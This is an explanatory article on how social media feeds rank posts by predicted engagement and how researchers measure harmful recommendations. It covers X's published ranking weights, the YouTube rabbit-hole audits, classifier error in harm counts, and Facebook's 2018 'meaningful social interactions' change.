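# Engagement Optimisation and Content Safety in Recommender Systems

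## How feeds are ranked, and what engagement and harm mean

A recommender system is software that selects and orders items for a particular person, such as posts on Facebook, videos on YouTube, films on Netflix or goods in an online shop. Unlike a search engine, it usually works without a query. *Building Human Values into Recommender Systems* (Stray, Halevy and colleagues, 2022) traces modern recommender systems to the collaborative filtering of the 1990s, which was based on the idea that people who liked one thing tend to like certain others. Social media platforms adopted them late. *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking* (Cunningham, Pandey and colleagues, 2024), a write-up of a workshop with staff from seven large platforms, reports that Instagram and Twitter (now X) switched to feeds ordered mainly by predicted engagement in 2016, and Reddit in 2021. Such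 feeds are usually compared with the chronological feed, which shows posts from the accounts a person follows, newest first.

Engagement means measured behaviour, such as clicks, likes, replies, shares, watch time, messages sent and return visits. Critics argue that ranking by engagement shows people more harmful material than they would otherwise see. Legislators have taken up this criticism, and *Better Feeds* (Moehring, Cooper and colleagues, 2025), a report by an expert group at the Knight-Georgetown Institute, counts more than 75 bills on social media algorithms in 35 US states in 2023 and 2024 alone. Many of the bills treat the chronological feed as the safe alternative, which the group thinks is a mistake.

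### From millions of posts to one feed

Platforms use engagement to decide which post to show a person at a given moment because every post shown produces an immediate record of what the user did with it. Their broader goals, revenue and returning users, don't help software make that choice. *Understanding Social Media Recommendation Algorithms*, from the Knight First Amendment Institute, gives this explanation and describes the steps that most large platforms share. X's "For You" feed can serve as the example because X published its working code and settings in August 2026.

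The system first makes a quick pass to select a shortlist of candidates, because scoring every post for every user would take far too long. On X, one component fetches recent posts from accounts the user follows, and others search for promising posts from accounts the user doesn't follow. This stage also removes duplicates, posts the user has already seen and posts from blocked accounts.

A model then predicts, for each remaining post, how likely this user is to like it, reply to it, repost it, copy its link, follow its author, mute the author, report it, and so on. The predictions rest mostly on behaviour: how did similar users respond to similar posts? The ranking formula turns them into one number:

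score = sum over all actions of (weight of the action × predicted probability of the action)

Cunningham and colleagues describe a weighted sum as the typical core of a ranking system, often with hundreds of further terms. The platform's staff choose the weights.

Filtering and ordering come last. X multiplies the score of posts from accounts the user doesn't follow by 0.75, lowers the scores of further posts by the same author (the second keeps 62.5 per cent of its score) and spaces out similar posts. Separate visibility rules remove posts with certain safety labels, and these rules are stricter for posts from accounts the user doesn't follow. *A Like Is Worth 0.5*, a walk-through of the code, reports that X selects 50 posts for 35 places to allow for those that fail the visibility check. Feed designers can therefore address harm with a term in the score that lowers a post's ranking or with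 a filter that removes the post.

### A worked example

In this example, a platform scores three candidate posts on two actions, giving a like a weight of 1 and a reply a weight of 10. Post B is an insult, and A and C are ordinary posts. A classifier has also estimated how likely each post is to be harmful, but the score does not yet include this estimate.

| Post | P(like) | P(reply) | P(harm) | Score with reply weight 10 | Score with reply weight 1 |
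|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.20 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.30 | 0.21 |
| B (insult) | 0.05 | 0.06 | 0.50 | 0.65 | 0.11 |
| C | 0.10 | 0.015 | 0.02 | 0.25 | 0.115 |

With the reply weight at 10, the insult (B) leads by a wide margin, and replies contribute 0.60 of its score of 0.65. If the ranker subtracts a penalty of λ × P(harm) from each score, B draws level with A when 0.65 − 0.50λ = 0.30 − 0.01λ, which gives a λ of about 0.71, and it falls below C at about 0.83. A λ of 0.6 would leave the ranking unchanged, even though it would look like a serious safety measure in the code.

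Thresholds of this sort also appear when posts spread through a network. In the Knight First Amendment Institute essay's simulation, cutting a post's chance of being seen by 10 per cent in every feed it enters leaves its total reach almost unchanged, but a 20 per cent cut reduces reach about tenfold because the post no longer travels beyond the poster's immediate network.

Reducing the weight on replies can also lower the insult's rank. The insult, B, ranks above A only if a reply counts for more than three times as much as a like. At a reply weight of 1, B comes last, narrowly (0.11 against C's 0.115), without any penalty or classifier. How far engagement and safety conflict therefore depends on which behaviours a platform counts as engagement and how heavily it weights them.

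The probabilities in the table are much higher than real ones, since users on most platforms engage with fewer than 1 per cent of the posts recommended to them. The tenfold ratio does match X's August weights, which Hutchinson (2026), in *X algorithm insights highlight key posting strategies*, gives as 0.5 for a like, about 5 for a reply and about 20 for copying a post's link. X also uses negative weights, including −43.2 for "not interested", −58.8 for muting the author and −234 for a report (Antipov, 2026, *Копирование ссылки ценнее лайка в 40 раз*).

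X's weights multiply the predicted probability that a particular viewer will act, not a count of what others have done. X's developers added a note to correct some readers of the code who had concluded that one report cancels 468 likes. The average predicted probability of a report is more than a thousand times lower than that of a like. On the scale of the worked example, X's report weight is −468, so B would lose its lead over A if its predicted chance of a report rose by about 1 in 1,300. But the report term gives little protection to a viewer who enjoys the insult, because the prediction is specific to that viewer, who is unlikely to report it.

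The weights also change over time. In *X AI ALGORITHM UPDATE*, a December 2026 thread that follows the code releases, Mick gives "not interested" a weight of −55.72 and a like 0.708. Mick also describes new labels for posts that fish for replies. Predicted replies to those posts would no longer count towards the score, but the public code does not make clear whether X has turned this rule on.

### What engagement stands in for

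Cunningham and colleagues distinguish four levels at which a platform can be said to maximise engagement. The first is the company's headline goals, such as daily users or revenue. The second is team goals, which staff check over six to twelve months against a group of users who did not get the new features. The third is the results of one- or two-week experiments used to decide whether a change goes live. The fourth is the predictions inside the ranking formula, where a click can matter a great deal even if it hardly matters to the headline goals.

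Retention, the choice to keep coming back, sits near the top. It can diverge from short-term engagement even when nobody is thinking about harm. In 2012 YouTube stopped maximising clicks alone and began combining them with watch time. Clicks fell at first, but retention rose in the long run. Platforms cannot wait months for feedback on each recommendation, so they look for early signs of retention. *Long-term User Engagement Optimization through Model-agnostic Downstream Rewards Learning* (2026) describes a recommender that counts very short views against an item, because people who open something for less than a second are more likely to abandon the session. Such a system still predicts behaviour, but further into the future.

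Stated preference is what users say they want to see. Platforms survey some users about single posts ("Is this post worth your time?") and train models to predict how other users would answer. Five of the seven platforms at the workshop did this. One reported a weak correlation, typically about 0.2, between predicted and actual answers. Answers also depend on wording, and people respond differently to "Do you like this post?" and "Is this post good for the world?" Surveys provide a check on behavioural data, but they also contain errors.

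Welfare, meaning what leaves a person better off, is even harder to measure. *The Value of Personalized Recommendations* (2025), a study of Netflix, measures how much viewing the company's recommendations generate but makes no precise claims about consumer welfare, because the same choice can have different welfare implications depending on the reason for it. Temptation is one such reason. *Towards welfare-oriented recommendations in activity-travel behavior* (2026) describes a model by Anwar and Hardt in which a recommender exploits the difference between what tempts users and what benefits them, steering them towards options with high engagement and low satisfaction.

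Temptation is not necessary for a gap, however. Besbes, Kanoria and Kumar (2024), in *The Fault in Our Recommendations*, build a model whose users never choose badly, and engagement still misses most of what matters to some of them. In each round the platform shows two items. The user takes the better one, or takes neither and does something else, which is worth zero on average. Popular items have the same positive value, V, for everyone. Niche items are worth (1 − p)/p to a small fraction p of users and −1 to the rest, so they too average zero. Random noise, of a form standard in economic models of choice, adds to the value of every option. For two items with values V₁ and V₂ this gives:

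engagement (chance that the user takes either item) = (e^V₁ + e^V₂) / (1 + e^V₁ + e^V₂)

utility (expected value of what the user ends up with) = ln(1 + e^V₁ + e^V₂)

When V is 1, two popular items produce engagement of 84.5 per cent and utility of 1.86. Replacing one of them with a niche item lowers engagement among the majority to 75.5 per cent. If 1 user in 100 loves the niche, the item is worth 99 to that user, but their engagement can rise only from 84.5 to 100 per cent, because a choice counts once whether it is worth 1 or 99. Averaged over all users, the enthusiasts add about 1 to utility and almost nothing to engagement. Besbes and colleagues prove that when the minority is small enough, the policy that maximises engagement never shows a niche item.

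Their alternative starts every user on one popular and one niche item, watches what the user picks, and returns to popular items once a taste for the niche looks less likely than it did at the start. For a platform that values only the present round, this lowers engagement by 10.6 per cent and raises utility by 29.3 per cent. For one that values each round at 99 per cent of the one before, it lowers engagement by 0.12 per cent and raises utility by 53.4 per cent. The test loses little engagement because it is short. In the limiting case that Besbes and colleagues solve, about nine in ten users without the taste see the mixed list only once.

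The figures depend heavily on the set-up, in which the enthusiasts' benefit grows without limit as their number shrinks. In simulations with smoother distributions, and with a platform that does not know the values in advance, the pattern held for part of the range tested. The model contains no harmful items, and its users do not tire of things or change their tastes, so it cannot show that engagement ranking spreads harm. It does show that when a feed is tuned purely for engagement, giving up a little engagement can benefit users greatly. Experiments are needed to test whether harm can be reduced with as little loss of engagement.

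### Harm, exposure and amplification

Harmful content has no single definition. In practice it is whatever a stated policy, a classifier, a human rater or a user survey marks as harmful, and these four methods give different results. One kind is toxic content, meaning text that a classifier scores as rude, hostile or disrespectful. Most such scores depend on the post and not on who is reading it. Cunningham and colleagues point out that this is a weakness, because diet videos may be fine for most people but bad for someone with an eating disorder, and a harassment classifier has no information about the history between two users. The P(harm) column in the worked example shows none of this, nor does it show the classifier's errors, which matter a great deal in audits of YouTube.

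Exposure is how much harmful content a user sees. The baseline is the feed the user would have had without the ranking under study, and amplification is the ratio of exposure in the ranked feed to exposure in the baseline. Suppose a ranked feed shows someone 100 posts a day, 3 of them harmful, and the baseline feed would have shown 80 posts, with 1.6 harmful ones on average. Amplification is 1.5 if exposure is measured as a share of posts (3 per cent against 2 per cent), and nearly 1.9 if it is measured as a count (3 posts against 1.6). The count gives a higher figure because a feed that holds attention gets people to scroll further and see more posts.

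The share of abusive posts in a feed and the number a user sees can point in opposite directions. Twitter kept one group of users on a chronological feed from 2016 onwards. Cunningham and colleagues cite a 2022 analysis in which this group saw about 38 per cent fewer posts a day than users of the ranked feed, with a rate of "marginally abusive" posts about 8 per cent higher. The ranked feed therefore had a slightly lower share of abusive posts, but the chronological group still saw about a third fewer of them a day (0.62 × 1.08 is about 0.67). Which measure matters depends on whether the concern is the feed's overall makeup or the user's experience, which the count reflects more closely.

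A chronological feed is not a neutral baseline either, because it rewards whoever posts most often, which Moehring and colleagues note invites spam. Platforms' chronological test groups also tend to keep some quality filters, and the ranked feed combines engagement predictions with penalties for low-quality content. Comparing the two feeds therefore doesn't isolate the effect of the engagement predictions. Even if the ranked feed contains fewer bad posts, the engagement weights may still favour them, with the penalties more than offsetting that effect.

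### Why engagement and harm might go together, and why they might not

People engage with content they dislike. Mark Zuckerberg wrote in 2018 that as content approaches the limit of what Facebook allows, "people will engage with it more on average", even when they say afterwards that they did not like it. He was summarising his own company's research, but other evidence is consistent with this. Stanford HAI's *Your ‘For You’ Algorithm Disagrees With You* (2026) reports on a study of 715 X users, which found that people are more likely to engage with posts they disagree with, and that posts at odds with a user's values are more likely to reach the algorithmic feed. Disagreement is not the same as harm, since a user may benefit from an argument.

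Zuckerberg called the pattern natural, but Moehring and colleagues object that ranking helps to produce it, because creators shape their posts to whatever the ranking rewards. Facebook's 2018 change to its feed would test this on a large scale. Users may change too, since a recommender that tries out new kinds of content on people can give them new interests, some of which may be harmful. There is little evidence on lasting change in users. Cunningham and colleagues report that ranking experiments typically move broad outcomes such as well-being or polarisation by less than 0.05 standard deviations over one to six months. However, experiments of that length would miss slow changes, and experiments on individual viewers miss what creators do.

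However, users can leave. Facebook once gave a random group of users a feed ranked with fewer quality terms, mainly by switching off the penalties for clickbait and ad-heavy pages. After a month the group was seeing about 0.4 per cent more posts, but after two years it was less active overall than other users. A company that cares about retention therefore has a selfish reason to limit some bad content, but it has to wait long enough to see the effect. Experiments that decide on launches usually run for a week or two, and over that period the worse feed would have looked better. People on chronological feeds also spend less time on the platform and return less often, so users leaving is not evidence against engagement ranking as a whole.

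Advertisers are the other restraint, though they also give platforms a reason to pursue engagement. Another Knight First Amendment Institute essay observes that companies tune feeds for session length and return visits because advertisers pay for attention. But advertisers dislike seeing their brands next to abuse, and Cunningham and colleagues list them among the reasons platforms care about quality. X's code can satisfy them without changing the ranking formula. After the posts are ranked, another component classifies them as brand-safe or not and rearranges them so that advertisements appear only beside the safe ones, which means an insult can stay in the feed.

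## YouTube: four ways of measuring harmful recommendations

In 2018 the sociologist Zeynep Tufekci wrote in *The New York Times* that YouTube "may be one of the most powerful radicalizing instruments of the 21st century". Critics described a "rabbit hole" in which someone watches an ordinary political video, takes YouTube's next suggestion, and keeps going until the suggestions come from white nationalists. YouTube itself said that recommendations accounted for 70 per cent of watch time. In 2019 it changed the recommender to spread less "borderline" content, which comes close to breaking its rules, and announced that watch time from such recommendations had fallen by half. In *Subscriptions and external links help drive resentful users to alternative and extremist YouTube channels*, Chen, Nyhan and colleagues (2022) pointed out that nobody outside YouTube had checked this claim against records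 of what people watched.

Outside researchers have used four methods to test the rabbit-hole story, and their results differ mostly because the methods measure different things. The data cover YouTube as people saw it in a web browser from 2016 to early 2023. The studies measure political extremity, usually judged by the channel a video comes from, so they leave out most other kinds of harmful content. Like comparisons with a chronological feed, they test the whole recommender rather than its engagement predictions alone.

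### Crawling the recommendation graph

In a crawl, researchers start from a set of channels, record what YouTube recommends beside their videos, and use the results to map the recommendations. In *Auditing Radicalization Pathways on YouTube*, Horta Ribeiro, Ottoni and colleagues (2019) produced an influential map from 349 channels in four groups. "Alt-right" channels embrace white supremacist ideas. "Alt-lite" channels deny embracing these ideas but flirt with them. The "Intellectual Dark Web" is a loose set of academics and podcast hosts who discuss subjects such as race and IQ without necessarily endorsing extreme views. The fourth group, large media channels, served as a comparison. Between May and July 2019, the team collected more than 2 million video recommendations and about 10,000 channel recommendations, which YouTube listed separately at the time.

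Horta Ribeiro and colleagues then simulated a viewer who starts at a channel in one group and follows five recommendations at random, favouring those that appear more often. When the viewer followed channel recommendations, about 4 per cent of walks from an Alt-lite channel reached an Alt-right channel. Of the walks from the Intellectual Dark Web, 1.5 per cent reached the Alt-right and about a quarter reached the Alt-lite. Slightly less than 1 per cent of walks from the media channels reached the Alt-lite. Video recommendations, which viewers meet far more often, almost never led to the Alt-right, with about 1 in 2,000 walks from the Alt-lite getting there. Even that figure depends on the researchers keeping the simulated viewer within their map, because more than three quarters of the video recommendations pointed to channels outside it.

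The mathematics of such walks shows how much depends on the starting point. In the model of Coupette, Neumann and Gionis (2023), in *Reducing Exposure to Harmful Content via Graph Rewiring*, each video j has a harm score c_j between 0 and 1. After watching video i, the viewer moves to video j with probability p_ij or stops altogether with probability α. Then

expected exposure from video i = sum over all videos j of F_ij × c_j, where F = (I − P)⁻¹

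P is the table of the probabilities p_ij, I is the identity matrix, and F_ij is the average number of times a viewer who starts at i sees j before stopping. Suppose that 2 per cent of the recommendations beside harmless videos lead to harmful ones, that 40 per cent of those beside harmful videos lead to other harmful ones, and that α is 0.1, which makes the average walk ten videos long. A viewer who starts at a harmless video then sees 0.27 harmful videos on average, and one who starts at a harmful video sees 1.79, counting the first. An auditor could therefore report that about 3 per cent or 18 per cent of the videos seen are harmful, depending on where the walks start.

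On real YouTube graphs with several hundred thousand recommendations, Coupette and colleagues halved the expected exposure to harmful content by replacing 100 recommendations, while keeping the lists at least 95 per cent as relevant. A small number of links seems to account for much of the exposure in such graphs, though the study involved no real viewers.

A crawl can show that recommendations lead from one channel to another, but not how many people follow them. Horta Ribeiro and colleagues also collected their recommendations without personalisation, so a committed viewer of the Alt-lite may have seen different ones. In 72 million comments, they found that roughly 40 per cent of those who commented on Alt-right channels in 2018 had in earlier years commented only on Alt-lite or Intellectual Dark Web channels. The comments don't show whether a recommendation, a friend or a link on another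 site brought these users to the Alt-right channels.

In *Systematic review*, Yesilada and Lewandowsky (2022) reviewed 23 studies of YouTube recommendations and concluded that the system "can facilitate pathways to problematic content". A crawl can show little more than that such pathways are possible. Crawls have also become harder to run because, as Efstratiou, Duskin and colleagues (2025) note in *Rabble-Rousers in the New King's Court*, YouTube's data interface for outside developers no longer offers the functions they needed.

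### Sock-puppet accounts

Sock-puppet accounts add the viewing history that most crawls lack. Haroon, Wojcieszak and colleagues (2023), in *Auditing YouTube's recommendation system for ideologically congenial, extreme, and problematic recommendations*, trained 100,000 of them. Each watched 100 political videos for 30 seconds apiece, all drawn from one of five bands between very left and very right. To place a video on this scale, the team looked at the people who had posted it on Twitter and counted how many well-known left-wing accounts (L) and right-wing accounts (R) those people followed:

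slant = (R − L) / (R + L)

After training, each sock puppet recorded its YouTube homepage. It then opened a video and followed the "up next" suggestions for up to 20 steps.

The homepage quickly came to match the training. The top suggestion was very right 65.5 per cent of the time for very-right accounts, and very left 58.0 per cent of the time for very-left accounts. The videos showed little sign of becoming more extreme along the trail. Among the very-right videos that very-right accounts watched, the average slant rose from 0.77 to 0.79, and on the left it went from −0.75 to −0.79. This is a narrow test, because every video in the very-right band already scores at least 0.6.

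More worryingly, the share of recommendations from 4,150 channels that earlier researchers had labelled as politically problematic rose from 1.2 per cent at the first step to 2.5 per cent at the tenth, then declined. Overall, 36.1 per cent of the accounts encountered at least one such recommendation, ranging from 32 per cent of left and centre accounts to 40 per cent of very-right ones. None of the training videos came from these channels.

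A cumulative figure like 36.1 per cent sounds much worse than the rate per recommendation. If every recommendation had the same 2 per cent chance of being problematic, about a third of accounts would receive at least one problematic recommendation within 20 (1 − 0.98²⁰ ≈ 0.33), without any rabbit-hole effect. The list is also broad, covering channels labelled "Socialist", "ReligiousConservative" or "IDW" (the Intellectual Dark Web) as well as QAnon and white identitarian channels. The doubling between the first and tenth steps is better evidence of drift, although the share stays small.

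The central objection to automated accounts is that they don't choose videos as people do. Haroon and colleagues concede that theirs always accepted the next suggestion, whereas a person may skip it, search for something else or stop watching. Few people watch 100 political videos in a row from one side. Efstratiou and colleagues describe a deeper version of the objection, that recommendations reflect what the system has learned from its users' behaviour. Without controlling for that behaviour, an auditor can't conclude that the algorithm is amplifying anything.

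*YouTube, The Great Radicalizer* (2022), an earlier version of the Haroon audit, defends the use of trained sock puppets. A real person's viewing record mixes the person's choices with the recommender's suggestions. A sock puppet chooses videos by a fixed rule, so any change in its recommendations along the trail must come from YouTube. Training the sock puppet also sets off the feedback loop that real users experience, which an account with no history would miss.

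The reply holds if the question is what YouTube would show someone with a given history who accepted every suggestion. We can't estimate real exposure from the answer without knowing how many people have such histories and how often they accept suggestions. We also can't use it to measure amplification, because there is no baseline. The objection is somewhat weaker for feeds such as YouTube Shorts and TikTok, where the next video arrives with a swipe and the user doesn't choose from a list. Researchers who pose as teenagers on Instagram and TikTok rely on this method, and a 2025 audit by Jung, Juneja and Mitra used it to look for COVID-19 misinformation on YouTube from different locations.

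### Records of real viewing

Browsing panels record what people actually watched. Hosseinmardi, Ghasemian and colleagues (2020), in *Examining the consumption of radical content on YouTube*, used the desktop browsing records of 309,813 Americans from 2016 to 2019, which included more than 21 million video views. News of every kind made up 11 per cent of viewing time. Far-right channels' share of viewing time grew from 0.17 per cent in 2016 to 0.30 per cent in 2019, but the group who watched mostly far-right news stayed very small, at about 0.05 per cent of users.

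Hosseinmardi and colleagues looked for the recommender's influence in the page people visited just before each video and in the order of videos within a session. The page before a far-right video was an outside website in 41 per cent of cases and another YouTube video in 36 per cent. If recommendations pulled people towards extremes, far-right videos should become more common as a session went on, but they did not in sessions of 20 videos or more. Viewers of far-right channels were also about three times as likely as the average YouTube user to read far-right websites. The team concluded that people were mostly following tastes they already had.

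Some of this evidence is weaker than it looks. The team counted visits from the YouTube homepage, along with searches and outside links, as evidence against the recommender's influence, but the homepage is personalised too. Visits from the homepage and from other videos together made up 44 per cent of the total for far-right videos, compared with 51 per cent for the mainstream left and 41 per cent for the centre. The far right still doesn't stand out, but recommendations may have contributed to nearly half of far-right views. Because 80 per cent of all sessions consisted of a single video, a test of what happens during long sessions misses most visits. The records also contain only the pages people opened, so they don't show which extreme suggestions people saw and ignored.

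Chen and colleagues filled that gap with data from 1,181 Americans, who let a browser extension save copies of the YouTube pages they visited between July and December 2020. The copies included the suggestions beside each video and showed whether the viewer subscribed to the channel. The researchers used expert lists of "alternative" channels, such as men's rights and anti-"social justice" ones, and "extremist" channels, such as white supremacist ones. They then defined conditions for a rabbit-hole event and applied them one after another.

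| Condition added | Share of all video visits | Share of participants |
|---|---|---|
| Followed a recommendation to an alternative or extremist video | 0.17% | 7.3% |
| The new channel was of a more extreme type than the last | 0.07% | 5.4% |
| The viewer did not subscribe to that channel | 0.02% | 4.7% |
| The viewer subscribed to no channel of that type | 0.01% | 3.0% |

Only 1.0 per cent of participants, or roughly a dozen people, met all the conditions and ended at an extremist channel. About 0.6 per cent of participants accounted for 80 per cent of the time spent on extremist channels, and 85 per cent of views of those channels came from people who subscribed to at least one of them. Time spent on these channels was also strongly associated with hostile sexism, measured for most participants in a survey two years earlier, in 2018.

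The extension recorded both which videos YouTube suggested and which suggestions people followed. Of the suggestions shown beside extremist videos, 54.3 per cent led to other extremist or alternative videos. Among the suggestions that viewers followed, the share was 73.8 per cent. The recommender offered these viewers a lot of similar material, and they chose it more often than they would have by picking at random.

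Chen and colleagues call their figures a lower bound, since their conditions exclude all later visits by someone who follows a recommendation to an extremist channel and subscribes. People who fell into a rabbit hole before 2019 would appear in the data as committed subscribers with long-standing resentments, as the typical heavy viewer did. Non-subscribers also received just over half of all recommendations to extremist videos, though they far outnumbered subscribers. And 3 per cent is still a lot of people on a platform with some 250 million users in the United States.

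### Counterfactual bots

A sock puppet has no tastes of its own to compare with its recommendations, and a browsing record doesn't show where the recommendations alone would have led. Hosseinmardi, Ghasemian and colleagues (2023), in *Causally estimating the effect of YouTube's recommender system using counterfactual bots*, combined the two methods to get a comparison. They took real viewing histories from a newer desktop panel and had four logged-in bots watch the first 60 videos of each, so that YouTube had the same information about all four. One bot then watched the next 60 videos that the real person had watched. Each of the others switched to a rule for its last 60: take the top suggestion in the sidebar, take a random one from the sidebar, or take a random one from the homepage. The difference between the paths gives what the team calls the user's preference:

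preference = partisanship of the real user's path − partisanship of the rule-following path

If the recommender were pushing people to extremes, the rule-following bots would end up with more partisan videos than the real user, and this number would be negative.

The gap was generally positive. The experiment used 125 histories, 93 of them from people who watched a lot of far-right news, a type that made up about 1 per cent of the histories in the panel. The team's baseline estimates of the gap were 0.029 for the top sidebar suggestion, 0.016 for random sidebar picks and 0.047 for the homepage, on a scale where the standard deviation between videos is 0.08. The paths hardly differed for viewers of centrist material. Each far-right video among the first 60 added about 0.003 to the gap. When bots only followed recommendations, the videos they watched did not become more partisan over time.

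In a further test, bots watched 30 far-right videos and then the videos in a centrist viewer's history. Far-right suggestions disappeared from the sidebar after 30 to 40 of the centrist viewer's videos, but a few still appeared on the homepage after 90. When the bots started with 120 far-right videos instead, the homepage took longer to adjust but the sidebar did not. People who want to get away from far-right recommendations can therefore do so fairly quickly, if they watch enough other videos.

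The team concludes that YouTube's recommender has, if anything, a moderating influence. Whether that follows depends on what the recommender is compared with. Suppose a sidebar lists 20 videos, 2 of them far-right. A bot choosing at random picks a far-right video 10 per cent of the time. A viewer who likes such videos picks one 60 per cent of the time, but would have found one only 30 per cent of the time without the sidebar. The recommender is moderating by the counterfactual-bot measure, because the bot's 10 per cent is lower than the viewer's 60. But it has doubled this viewer's exposure compared with no recommendations, from 30 per cent to 60.

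The bot experiment can't distinguish these cases, because the real histories come from people who were already seeing YouTube's recommendations. Part of what the formula counts as preference may therefore be the recommender's influence. Measuring amplification properly requires changing what real people see, as researchers have done on X. The experiment is still strong evidence against the version of the rabbit-hole story in which a passive viewer clicks on whatever comes next and drifts towards extreme videos.

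Another practical limit is that the bots squeezed months of viewing into two or three days. They ran in early 2023, so their results don't cover what the recommender did before the 2019 changes. About 20 per cent of the videos had no partisanship score. Partisanship scores also don't measure harm, since a calm far-right lecture and a violent threat from the same channel could get the same score.

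Measuring exposure also doesn't show how recommendations affect viewers. *Short-term exposure to filter-bubble recommendation systems has limited polarization effects* reports experiments in which YouTube-style recommendations had limited effects on viewers' politics. These short-term experiments don't show what years of exposure might do.

### How classifier errors distort the count

Each of these methods needs a way to decide which videos are extreme or harmful, and when harmful videos are rare, small error rates can badly distort the results. If 100 of 10,000 videos are harmful, a classifier that catches 80 per cent of the harmful ones and wrongly flags 2 per cent of the rest will flag 80 harmful videos and 198 harmless ones. More than 70 per cent of the 278 flagged videos are then harmless, and the auditor reports a rate of 2.8 per cent when the true rate is 1 per cent.

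An auditor who knows both error rates can undo the damage:

true rate = (reported rate − false-alarm rate) / (detection rate − false-alarm rate)

Here that gives (0.0278 − 0.02) / (0.80 − 0.02) = 0.01, or 1 per cent. But the correction is sensitive to the assumed false-alarm rate. If the auditor assumes 2.5 per cent instead of 2, the corrected figure is only 0.4 per cent.

A classifier can do well on a test set and still have this problem. In *Re-ranking Using Large Language Models for Mitigating Exposure to Harmful Content*, Oak, Haroon and colleagues (2025) used a labelled collection of 9,832 harmful and 2,679 harmless YouTube videos. With that balance, over 99 per cent of the videos flagged by the classifier in the example would be harmful, compared with 29 per cent on the 10,000 videos above. Oak and colleagues add that classifiers miss new kinds of harm, such as a dangerous challenge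 that has just begun to spread among teenagers, until someone labels examples and retrains the classifiers.

Classifier errors also distort comparisons. Suppose a recommender doubles the true rate of harmful videos from 1 to 2 per cent. The classifier flags 2.8 per cent of videos before the increase and 3.6 per cent after it, so the rate appears to rise by a factor of 1.3 instead of 2. The classifier can also show amplification where there is none if its false-alarm rate differs between two feeds. If it wrongly flags 3 per cent of harmless videos in a feed full of heated political talk, but 2 per cent in an ordinary feed, it will flag 3.8 per cent of all videos in the political feed and 2.8 per cent in the ordinary one, even if 1 per cent of the videos in each are harmful.

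Most of the YouTube studies use lists of channels labelled by experts instead of classifiers of this kind, but these lists miss channels that nobody has catalogued. Haroon and colleagues suspect that this is why problematic recommendations seemed to decline after the tenth step. Lists also give every video on a channel the same label. Joe Rogan's podcast accounts for 21.8 per cent of the time that Chen's participants spent on alternative channels, so reclassifying that one channel would cut the total by about a fifth. Horta Ribeiro and colleagues had put Rogan in the Intellectual Dark Web, the mildest of their three political groups.

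When researchers looked up the videos in the 2020 browsing study, 20.1 per cent were no longer available. Some had been made private, and YouTube had removed others for breaking its rules, including everything on the conspiracy channel Infowars. Excluding the missing videos would have removed some of the material the study was about, so the researchers trained a model to predict their labels from what people had watched and read before and after each one. They accepted a label only when the model's confidence was fairly high, so their main figures for far-right viewing are low estimates.

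### Are 8 to 10 per cent of recommendations harmful?

Some papers cite a much higher figure than any of these. Oak and colleagues, for instance, write that 8 to 10 per cent of recommendations "pose detectable risks to users". The figure comes from *8%–10% of algorithmic recommendations are 'bad', but…* (Hilbert, Thakur and colleagues, 2023), which pooled 151 audits, 86 of them on YouTube, from 33 studies. On average, 10.1 per cent of the recommendations in an audit were "bad", meaning potentially harmful. The median was 5.9 per cent, and the most common result was between 0 and 2.5 per cent.

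A few extreme audits raise the average, and removing three of them lowers it to 8.9 per cent. One, a 2016 study of YouTube's service for children, started from videos unsuitable for children and found that 94.9 per cent of recommendations were also unsuitable. Another searched for conspiracy theories on Yandex, the Russian search engine, and found conspiracy content in 72 per cent of the results. The third followed recommendations from a popular toy channel on ordinary YouTube and found that adult content reached 58 per cent.

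"Bad" covers vaccine misinformation, political radicalisation, videos unsuitable for children, material linked to mental health problems, and race and gender bias in job searches. Hilbert and six co-authors translated each study's own categories into "good", "bad" and "neutral" in weekly meetings, and they say these judgements are subjective. In 44 of the audits, the "recommendations" were search results, often for phrases like "flat earth", where someone had asked for the material.

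How the auditors primed their accounts also affects the results. Of the 151 audits, 50 began from "bad" material, where few viewers start, 80 from neutral material and 21 from "good". "Bad" starts led to "bad" recommendations 10.5 per cent of the time. The random walk predicts a lower rate from "good" starts, and the rate was 3.3 per cent when four audits from the toy-channel study are excluded. Including them raises it to 9.5 per cent.

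Hilbert and colleagues found no significant difference between platforms or between types of harm, and they take this as support for treating recommenders as one kind of product. But the results range from 0 to 95 per cent, so a real difference could easily go undetected. They also compare their average with the 7 to 12 per cent of food samples that inspectors find defective, and argue for a regulator like the US Food and Drug Administration. The case for a regulator may well be good, but the comparison requires a representative sample of recommendations, and the average gives each audit the same weight, whether it examined a search that millions of people make or one that hardly anyone does.

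The estimate is best read as the rate researchers found at starting points where they had reason to look for harm. To estimate the rate for an ordinary viewer, they would have to weight each starting point by how often people begin there. Chen's panel gives a rough idea of those weights for political extremism on YouTube in 2020. About 97 per cent of the videos participants watched came from neither alternative nor extremist channels, and YouTube very rarely recommended videos from either kind of channel alongside them.

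## Facebook: the 2018 ranking change and the 2020 election experiments

In January 2018 Mark Zuckerberg changed the goal of the teams behind Facebook's News Feed, the ranked list of posts at the centre of the site, from helping people find relevant content to helping them have more "meaningful social interactions" (MSI) with friends and family. Outsiders know far more about this change than about any change to YouTube's recommender. Frances Haugen, a former employee, leaked a large set of internal documents in 2021, including some on teenagers and Instagram. The company, which has called itself Meta since October 2021, also cooperated with academics who ran experiments on real users' feeds during the 2020 US election. These experiments gave the academics the comparison that the YouTube studies lacked.

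### What the new formula rewarded

*Facebook Tried to Make Its Platform a Healthier Place* (Hagey and Horwitz, 2021), a *Wall Street Journal* report on the leaked documents, describes the points system Facebook used to measure success. A like earned 1 point, a reaction (an emoji such as a heart or an angry face) or a reshare without text earned 5, and a significant comment, message or reshare earned 30. Multipliers then adjusted the points according to whether the people involved were friends, strangers or members of the same group. In the earlier worked example, an insult overtook an ordinary post once a reply counted for more than three likes. Facebook gave a significant comment 30 times as many points as a like, and the system as reported did not account for tone, so a furious comment could earn as much as a kind one.

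The weight on reactions predated MSI. The Week's *Facebook reportedly gave the angry emoji 5 times as much weight*, summarising a *Washington Post* report on company documents, dates it to 2017. Facebook took a reaction as a sign that a post had made a stronger emotional impression than a like would indicate, according to Nieman Lab (2021). One employee warned at the time that the weighting could fill feeds with more controversial than agreeable content.

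Facebook put the first version of MSI together in just over a month, according to an internal note from December 2017 that CNN Business obtained. A spokeswoman replied that MSI was not a "sea change", since Facebook had already factored likes, comments and shares into the feed. She also said that the company had drawn on a lot of research and tested several versions before launch.

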